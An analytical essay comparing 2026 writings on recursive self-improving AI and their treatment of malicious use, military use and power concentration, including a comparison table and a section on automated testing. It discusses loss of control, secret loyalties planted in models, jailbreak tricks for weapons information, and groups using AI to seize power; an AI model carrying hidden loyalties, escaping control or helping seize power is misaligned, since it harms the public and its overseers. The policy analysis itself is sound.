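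They warn about misuse in the second future. If a small staff can do the work of a huge one, an authoritarian government can watch its whole population, and propagandists can tailor manipulation to each person on a scale no human team could manage. This is the 2018 argument about cheap labour with much larger numbers. In the third future, where the AI would be most powerful, they write mainly about whether people would lose control of it, and they no longer mention the authoritarian government or the propagandists. This omission is a little odd, because a government that kept control of such an AI would be more dangerous than before.

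Favaro and Clark think the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. They expect that Anthropic would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly carries on "could inherit the lead". They cite a nuclear missile treaty as an example of successful verification, but they don't discuss military uses of AI.

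Some people doubted that Anthropic meant its call to slow down, which came only days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he didn't think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown anyway. A promise that depends on everyone else stopping first does commit the company to very little if nobody else stops. It could still be sincere, since a company that paused alone might let a less careful one take the lead.

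In September, Chan and colleagues published their paper on an intelligence explosion, the only one of these texts to cover all three dangers. Besides the loss of checks on power and the decisive military lead, they warn about biological and cyber attacks that could arrive before society has defences against them. They want governments to fund medical countermeasures, share information about incidents, run war games and make clear in advance how they would respond to a rival's project. They also say that an intelligence explosion is far from certain, as Olson (2026) notes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

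Neither Rocktäschel nor Socher is among the paper's 22 authors, but Clune co-authored it four months after Recursive launched, so he evidently accepts that people might misuse the technology or seize power with it. The paper lists his affiliations as the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. It doesn't mention Recursive, which he co-founded to do work that the paper says governments should supervise. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, but Jakub Pachocki is still listed under OpenAI and Clark under Anthropic.

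That supervision could well apply to Recursive. Chan and colleagues think the strictest rules should cover companies whose AI is at the frontier of AI research or passes some threshold of ability at it. A company could meet that test even with few employees and a modest computer budget.

The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), has the angriest tone. It reports that in November a group including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the writer Rutger Bregman, Nobel laureates and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face signed a statement against Anthropic. They want to curb the company's "political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and two of its co-founders signed the statement.

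Only this statement accuses a particular company of seeking power. It also treats power concentration as already happening, through lobbying and money, whereas Chan and colleagues worry mostly about what a company or state could do with much better AI. As evidence, the institute says that experts have criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic for weakening American states' efforts to regulate AI, and that the company has told investors self-improvement is its competitive advantage. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for laws that make its competitors stop too. Most of the statement is about loss of control, though, and it doesn't explain how influence over a bill would lead to lasting dominance. It also doesn't mention Recursive, a company named after self-improving AI.

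| | Malicious use | Military use | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clune, May** | No user named. Automated tests could find and patch weaknesses | Not named | No holder named. Rethink resource allocation for the least well-off |
| **Anthropic, June** | A small staff does the work of thousands, which allows mass surveillance and tailored manipulation. No separate remedy | Not named | Whoever carries on during a pause could inherit the lead. Verify that everyone has stopped |
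| **Chan and colleagues, September** | Biological and cyber attacks arrive before defences. Fund medical countermeasures and prepare for emergencies | A modest lead becomes decisive, or rivals strike first. Agreements, verification and clear deterrence | One group can out-think all the others. Reporting, resident inspectors, and AI that obeys the law |
| **Future of Life Institute, November** | Not named | Not named | Anthropic gains political influence and technological dominance. Curb its influence, stop, and bind competitors by law |

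Anthropic's example of authoritarian surveillance could go in the first or the last column, since a government that watches everyone harms people and makes itself harder to remove.

### Careful builders and automated testing

The advocates' best answer to these warnings combines Clune's second and third reasons: if someone is going to build self-improving AI anyway, it is better for people who worry about safety to do it, and their open-ended algorithms can search for dangers faster than human testers can. Besides Rainbow Teaming and the self-play games, Clune cites Automated Capability Discovery, in which one AI model invents tasks to test what another can and can't do. He expects such methods to find weaknesses and patch them automatically.

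There is some good evidence that AI can do safety research. Favaro and Clark describe an experiment on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how well the weak model did alone, and how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. The aim was to close the gap between those two scores using only the weak model's supervision. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 total hours of work, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. People still chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

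Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on old changes to its software and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, because human engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

In its first weeks, a project using Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, faster than people could patch them. Clune's hope of automatic patching is realistic for a company's own model, which the company can retrain whenever it finds a problem. It is less realistic for hospitals and power stations, which may leave a known flaw open for months while attackers run the same kind of search.

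Of the three dangers, this testing works best against malicious use, mainly when the malicious person is a customer. If testers find a trick that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the company can block it before a criminal tries it. It fails if the criminal steals the model or runs it without the company's protections, or if the malicious person works at the company.

Testing does almost nothing to prevent military use. Armies also want AI that doesn't fail in surprising ways, so a well-tested system would make a better weapon. A careful builder could help by turning down military contracts, but Clune promises care about safety and alignment without saying which customers Recursive would refuse.

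It does even less about power concentration when the owner runs the tests, because an owner who wants to seize power needs AI that reliably obeys and would gladly find and remove anything that made it disobey.

Outside auditors could use the same tools to protect the public. A search that keeps inventing new tests might find a secret loyalty that an ordinary checklist would miss. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators examine AI systems before companies use them internally. Clune writes that Recursive will prioritise safety and do more as the technology becomes more powerful, but he doesn't say whether anyone outside the company will be able to check.
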